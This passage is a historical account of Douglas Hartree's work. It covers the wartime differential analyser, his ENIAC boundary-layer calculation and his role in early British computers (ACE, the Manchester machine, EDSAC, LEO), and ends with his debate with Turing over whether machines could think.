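When the war began, Manchester had the only full-size analyser in Britain, and the Ministry of Supply took over its use. Hartree joined the ministry, at first to work on anti-aircraft rockets, and supervised the machine when his other duties allowed. Four of his younger colleagues, Nicolas Eyres, Phyllis Nicolson, Jack Howlett and Jack Michel, ran it from day to day. They worked on the paths of shells, automatic radar tracking of aircraft, radio propagation, underwater explosions and the stability of aircraft. They also solved diffusion and shock-wave equations for the British atomic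 bomb project.

When the Navy recovered its first German magnetic mine, a team from the Admiralty travelled to Manchester with questions about how it fired. Darwin recalls that Hartree studied the questions for two hours and answered them without using the analyser.

Problems of heat flow showed how much the number of integrators mattered. In suitable units, the temperature θ along a bar obeys

∂θ/∂t = ∂²θ/∂x²

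The analyser could vary only one independent variable continuously, so the other had to change in steps. Hartree's group could step through time and have the machine integrate along the bar at each step. This needed only two or three integrators, but the temperatures at both ends of the bar were given, so every step was a two-point boundary problem. A full solution could take several hundred runs and several weeks.

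Mathematicians at Sheffield suggested dividing the bar into points instead and letting time run continuously. The equation for point j is then

dθⱼ/dt = (θⱼ₊₁ − 2θⱼ + θⱼ₋₁)/(δx)²

where δx is the distance between points. A point at 60 degrees with neighbours at 100 and 40 warms up, because 60 is below the neighbours' average of 70. All the points change together, and the operators can feed in the temperatures at the ends as the machine runs. The work took about half an hour, but it needed one integrator for each point, and Manchester had eight. Hartree later regretted that Britain had no analyser with 12 or 16, which he believed could have contributed much more to the war.

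The same shortage kept most of the work on the magnetron off the machine. The magnetron was the valve that generated short radio waves for radar, and in 1940 nobody understood it well. Its electrons move through electric and magnetic fields, but their own charge alters the electric field. Hartree recognised this as a self-consistent field problem, with electron paths in place of wave functions.

Two second-order equations describe an electron moving in a plane, and solving them takes four integrators before any multiplication. Multiplying two varying quantities could take two more, and one electron's path was only a small part of the calculation. So Hartree devised numerical methods for a small team who worked in parallel, using Marchant desk calculators. Darwin lists the magnetron among the analyser's wartime problems, but the Complete Dictionary and Durand-Richard both describe work at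 desks. Slater was studying the same questions in America, and the two countries shared their results. Hartree's reports remained secret and he published nothing on the subject in research journals, so he received little credit for the theory.

In 1942 Hartree set up and chaired an interdepartmental panel on servomechanisms, the Servo Panel. A servomechanism measures the difference between where something is and where it should be, and drives a motor to reduce that difference, as when a gun follows a radar signal. Engineers working on guns, aircraft and chemical plant had been solving similar problems but describing them in different terms. The panel brought together industry and the armed services' ministries, arranged lectures and promoted a common vocabulary. It did much to establish control engineering in Britain after the war, although some results were lost. Darwin mentions one on automatic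 following, by Hartree and P. J. Daniell of Sheffield, which people forgot when the war ended and Americans rediscovered ten years later.

### Cambridge and the other copies

The most important copy of the Meccano model was at Cambridge. John Lennard-Jones, the professor of theoretical chemistry, also needed wave functions. In 1935 he had J. B. Bratt build a four-integrator model, with advice from Hartree and Porter. Bratt used larger discs, hardened steel wheels, two-stage torque amplifiers and devices to take up the play in the screws. The integrators were accurate to 0.15 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent of Bush's machine.

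Maurice Wilkes, a young radio physicist, saw the model at a lecture Hartree gave in 1936. He used it to study radio waves in the upper atmosphere and took charge of it when Bratt left at the end of the year. In 1937 Elizabeth Monroe added a fifth integrator for a problem in nuclear physics. The university then founded a Mathematical Laboratory around a full-size analyser, with Wilkes to supervise its construction. The new machine arrived in the autumn of 1939 and went straight into war work.

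Irwin cites an estimate that scientists around the world built about 15 Meccano analysers for serious research. Schools built simpler ones to teach calculus. No known evidence supports the story that a Meccano analyser helped to design the bouncing bomb used in the 1943 Dambusters raid, and neither Porter nor Wilkes could confirm it when Irwin consulted them.

Electronic digital computers were much faster and more accurate than the analysers and made them obsolete. An analyser could be trusted to about three figures, and a fourth would have required parts about ten times as precise. R. E. Beard had already built a six-integrator machine for actuarial work, but it was not accurate enough. Each new kind of equation also meant days of rearranging shafts and gears. After the war Wilkes turned the Cambridge laboratory to building an electronic computer, EDSAC, and the radio physicist Harry Whale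 bought the old Meccano model for £100. He took it to New Zealand, where, according to MOTAT's *A Meccano computer*, government scientists later used it for hydroelectric schemes and to predict rabbit populations. By the time Darwin wrote Hartree's obituary, most of the analysers in research institutions were idle.

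## ENIAC, the first British computers and what Hartree said of them

In 1945 Hartree toured American computing projects for the British government. At Harvard he saw the Mark I, which read its instructions from punched paper tape. In Philadelphia he saw ENIAC, an electronic machine that J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly were still building at the University of Pennsylvania to calculate shell trajectories for the US Army. It was not yet public. He went back in the summer of 1946 because, according to the Complete Dictionary, the US War Department had invited him to explore what ENIAC could do for science. He ran a problem of his own on it during that visit.

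ENIAC was a digital machine that counted electrical pulses with about 18,000 valves. Hartree described it in *The ENIAC, an Electronic Computing Machine*, an article in Nature in October 1946.

### Setting up ENIAC

ENIAC's forty panels, each about eight feet high, stood round three sides of a room. Its basic units were twenty accumulators, each of which held one ten-digit number and could add another to it. Operators set up a calculation by plugging in cables and turning switches.

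To add the number in accumulator A to the one in accumulator B, for example, they plugged A's output and B's input into the same group of wires, connected both units to one control wire, and set the switches so that A would transmit and B would receive. A pulse on the control wire then started both units at once. The addition took 200 microseconds (millionths of a second). One of the units then sent a pulse along another control wire to start the next operation.

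Most long calculations repeat a short sequence of operations many times. A unit called the master programmer took the pulse from the end of the sequence and sent it back to the beginning. It could also switch to a different sequence after a set number of repeats or when a chosen number changed sign.

ENIAC multiplied two ten-digit numbers in just under 3 milliseconds, so it could do ten million multiplications in a little over eight hours. Its weakness was its small memory. A multiplication tied up four of the twenty accumulators, and a division another four. The machine could store further numbers on punched cards, but punching or reading a card took as long as two or three thousand additions. Hartree found that the shortage of memory often determined which method one could use.

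### The boundary layer in four minutes

Air flowing past a wing slows in a thin layer next to the surface, called the boundary layer. At high speeds the air is also compressible and friction heats it, so one has to solve the equations for its motion and temperature together. Hartree had to solve three simultaneous nonlinear equations, with three conditions at the surface and two far from it. This was a two-point boundary problem with two unknown starting values.

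The outer boundary conditions strictly applied at infinity, but Hartree knew he could impose them at x = 5 without affecting the first six figures. ENIAC covered the range in 250 steps of 0.02. He used small steps because they allowed a simple integration formula, which took up little memory.

Each trial integration missed the two outer conditions by some amounts e₁ and e₂. In outline, the corrections δp and δq to the two starting values come from a pair of linear equations:

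a δp + b δq = −e₁

c δp + d δq = −e₂

Here a, b, c and d are the rates at which the results at x = 5 change with the starting values. Hartree already had approximate values for these rates. Because the original equations were nonlinear, the master programmer had to alternate between integrating and correcting until the errors were small enough. ENIAC then ran the solution once more and punched a card at every step.

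A trial took about half a minute. The final run took more than two minutes, mainly because of the punching, and the whole process took about four minutes. Nobody had to touch the machine between runs. A typical two-point problem had taken the Manchester analyser nearly four hours.

Darwin's obituary of Hartree illustrates this kind of self-correction with a machine that adjusts a gun's aim each time it calculates that the shot would miss. Hartree's problem was harder because he had to correct two starting values at once.

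Automatic running also had dangers. In his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in October 1946, Hartree admitted that he had not realised what would happen if ENIAC had to divide by zero. A human computer would have asked what to do, but ENIAC divided by subtracting the divisor until the remainder became negative, which never happens when the divisor is zero. Crispin Rope, who bought the published lecture as a schoolboy, recalls the story in a profile of Hartree in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2010).

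Civilians had programmed ENIAC before Hartree, although the LEO Computers Society calls him the first to do so. The physicists Nicholas Metropolis and Stanley Frankel, both civilians, had used it for a hydrogen bomb calculation for Los Alamos in the winter of 1945–46. The women who set up its problems from day to day were also civilians. Hartree thanked one of them, Kathleen McNulty, and the mathematician D. H. Lehmer for their help. Rope makes the more plausible claim that Hartree was the first person from outside the United States to program ENIAC.

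Hartree and W. F. Cope published the boundary-layer work in 1948. Rosenhead, in *Referee's report by Louis Rosenhead* (1947), called it a valuable critical survey and noted its description of ENIAC. In 1971, when Sperry Rand was in court over the ENIAC patent, P. A. Michaels asked the Royal Society how much of the description of the computations had been in the first draft (*Letter from P A Michaels*, 1971). The date of ENIAC's first public use mattered because American law barred patents on inventions that had been in public use for more than a year before the application. The court struck the patent down in 1973, partly because of the Los Alamos calculations.

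### ACE and the Manchester machine

Hartree did not design any of the first British computers. He helped others to get money, information and users for them.

In April 1944 a committee that included Hartree recommended a mathematical section at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Teddington. Its first tasks were to find out whether automatic telephone equipment could do scientific calculations and to develop electronic computing devices. Alan Turing joined the new Mathematics Division the following year. In February 1946 he presented a complete design for a stored-program computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), which he expected to cost £11,200. A stored-program computer holds its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so it can be given a new list of instructions for each problem without being rewired.

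Hartree supported the division, but Turing designed ACE. Turing gave seven lectures on it in the winter of 1946–47, and Hartree (1947) took notes on the last two, which he later passed on to Wilkes. NPL had hoped the Post Office would build the machine, but its engineers were too busy restoring the telephone system after the war. A smaller version, the Pilot ACE, ran its first program in May 1950.

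Darwin was then the director of NPL. Simon Lavington, in *Early British Computers* (1980), thinks Darwin probably saw ACE as a single computer for the whole country. In February 1946 the mathematician Max Newman asked the Royal Society for money to set up a computing laboratory at Manchester, and the Society consulted both Hartree and Darwin. Darwin opposed the grant because he thought ACE would be enough. Hartree supported the grant, and Newman got the money.

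Rope gives Hartree too much credit by moving directly from this grant to the successful Manchester computer. Newman had planned to use an American storage tube, the Selectron, which was long delayed. Freddie Williams, who had worked with Hartree on the analyser before the war, arrived in December 1946 as professor of electrical engineering, with his colleague Tom Kilburn. They stored digits as spots of charge on the screen of a cathode-ray tube. The charge leaked away in about a fifth of a second, so they renewed the spots before then. Their first small machine was working in June 1948. Lavington reports that Williams did not need extra funding for his research at the time, and Hartree had already left for Cambridge. The grant supported Newman's plans for using computers in pure mathematics, but the engineers built the machine.

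Darwin's plan for a single computer depended partly on the same people. He asked Williams to help with ACE, but Williams declined the contract because he found its terms restrictive and did not want to follow Turing's approach.

### EDSAC and LEO

Hartree had more direct influence at Cambridge. Wilkes had returned from war work in 1945 to run the Mathematical Laboratory, but he could not learn much about the American projects without permission. Hartree wrote to Philadelphia and got it, and gave Wilkes a copy of the report on his American tour. Wilkes mentions this in a letter of 2 April 1946 that Lavington reprints. Hartree also arranged for Wilkes to attend lectures on stored-program computers in Philadelphia that summer. Wilkes began to design EDSAC on the boat home.

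EDSAC stored numbers and instructions as pulses of sound in tubes of mercury about five feet long. A pulse reached the far end in about a thousandth of a second, and a circuit there detected it and sent it round again. The 32 main tubes had room for 512 numbers of 36 binary digits, or for a mixture of numbers and instructions. EDSAC took 1.4 milliseconds to add two numbers, seven times as long as ENIAC, but it had a much larger memory and nobody had to rewire it for each problem.

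Keeping the instructions in memory also let a program change them. On EDSAC, the instruction A24 added the number in location 24 to a running total. To add up the hundred numbers in locations 24 to 123, a program could carry out A24, change the 24 to 25, and repeat this until it reached the last number, so the programmer did not have to write a hundred addition instructions.

EDSAC ran its first program in May 1949 and provided a regular service from early 1950. Wilkes's group had a library of subroutines on paper tape. A subroutine is a group of instructions for a standard operation, such as finding a square root, written once and used in many programs. According to Rope, Hartree had seen the need for subroutines in 1946, before any stored-program computer was working. He contributed to the EDSAC library, but he mainly worked with the people who wanted to use the machine, advising them on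 their problems and giving the lectures that became his textbook. He also supervised research that used EDSAC to study the structure of atoms.

The catering company J. Lyons & Co., which ran teashops and bakeries, wanted a computer for its office work. Two of its managers, T. R. Thompson and Oliver Standingford, visited Herman Goldstine at Princeton on 12 May 1947. Goldstine, who had helped develop ENIAC for the army, told Hartree about them. A week later Hartree invited them to meet him and Wilkes, according to Thompson's diary of the project, from which Lavington prints extracts.

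They came to Cambridge in July. In November the Lyons board gave £2,500 towards EDSAC and lent Wilkes one of its staff for six months. Lyons then hired an engineer, John Pinkerton, to build its own version, LEO (Lyons Electronic Office). On 5 September 1951 LEO processed figures for the company's bakeries accurately, but unreliable equipment still kept it from doing the job regularly. Hartree's contribution was a well-timed introduction. Wilkes supplied the design, and Lyons had to work out how to get large amounts of office data in and out of the machine. The company's computer business later named its headquarters Hartree House.

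### How many computers Britain needed

Hartree is often remembered for a remark that Britain needed only three or four computers. In the version with four, usually dated 1950, he lists one machine each at Cambridge, Manchester and NPL, and adds that there ought to be one in Scotland. The usual source for this version is Lavington's 1980 book.

The earliest version in print seems to be Vivian Bowden's, in a lecture that *American Scientist* published in 1970. The engineering firm Ferranti had hired Bowden to sell the commercial version of the Manchester computer. He recalled that when he went to Hartree for advice, Hartree told him that three machines then under construction, at Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations the country would ever need. The website Aldermary quotes part of the passage while discussing a similar remark attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM,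 which nobody has been able to trace to him.

Bowden also recalled that Hartree advised Ferranti to stop trying to sell computers. The evidence is thin, since it is one man's memory of a private conversation about twenty years earlier. Bowden joined Ferranti in 1950, when EDSAC was already running, so at least one detail of his account is probably wrong. The advice also fits poorly with Hartree's support for a second machine in 1946 and his letter to Lyons in 1947. He may have been thinking only of scientific calculations. If he did say it, he still badly underestimated demand, since Ferranti sold nine machines of the Mark 1 type and later about 38 of its Pegasus computers.

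### The "electronic brain"

Admiral Mountbatten's speech about the new machines at the end of October 1946 put the phrase "electronic brain" into the newspapers. *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, mentions that one of the machines could be made to play chess, and quotes Mountbatten on a "revolution of the mind".

On 7 November the *Daily Telegraph* published an interview in which Hartree compared the gain in speed to travelling from London to Cambridge in five seconds and said that "we cannot conceive how they will affect our civilisation". Rope also quotes him as saying, at about this time, that computers might influence civilisation as much as nuclear power, but does not give the original source. In his inaugural lecture Hartree mentioned economic, medical and sociological problems that nobody could yet study because they required too much computing.

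*The Times* printed a letter from Hartree on the same day as the interview, objecting to the term "electronic brain" because the machines could not think for themselves. The letter was consistent with the interview, because he expected computers to change the world by doing arithmetic quickly, which did not require them to think.

Darwin was less cautious when he announced ACE on the radio two days later, saying that it would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines. Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, compares this with Hartree's broadcast that December. Hartree accepted that a machine had "a limited amount of judgement" if it could test a result and choose its next step accordingly. But he rejected the comparison with a brain because the programmer had to work out all the possible courses of action in advance.

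He developed the argument in *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949), based on lectures he gave in Illinois. He argued that the designer and the programmer do all the thinking beforehand, and the machine follows their instructions. He cited Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Babbage never completed, could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform but could not originate anything. Hartree added that this did not rule out a machine that could learn, perhaps through something like a conditioned reflex. He thought it an exciting question whether such a machine was possible.

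Turing had already answered the main argument in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He agreed that a machine does only what its instructions tell it, unless it makes a mistake, but said the instructions could include rules for changing those instructions. After a long run, they might have changed beyond recognition and do the work better than the originals, in a way the programmer had not foreseen. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who had learned much from his master but added much more by his own work, and he thought one would have to call it intelligent.

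In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing quoted Hartree's passage on learning and agreed with it. He argued that Lovelace had no evidence that the Analytical Engine could learn, but that if any digital machine could learn, a large and fast enough Analytical Engine could imitate it with the right program. He also answered the claim that machines can never surprise us by saying that they often surprised him, because knowing the rules does not mean knowing everything that follows from them. Hartree's boundary-layer calculation is a modest example, since he planned every step but did not know the correct starting values until ENIAC found them. ENIAC never changed its method, so this was still far from learning. To make a machine that could learn, Turing suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it.

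Hartree returned to the subject on 5 May 1951, in the first of five BBC talks by British computer pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, reconstructs the talks from transcripts, since no recordings survive. Hartree explained how a program could modify its own instructions, but warned listeners not to conclude that the machine was thinking. Someone had to program the modifications too, and the machine carried them out "literally and blindly and without thinking". He conceded that playing chess would come very near to what people ordinarily call thinking, but he thought that Lovelace's words still applied because a programmer would have to supply the sequence of operations.

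Turing spoke ten days later. He agreed that nobody could reasonably call the existing machines, with their current programs, brains. But he argued that if a real brain is a sort of machine, a digital computer with a suitable program should be able to behave like a brain.
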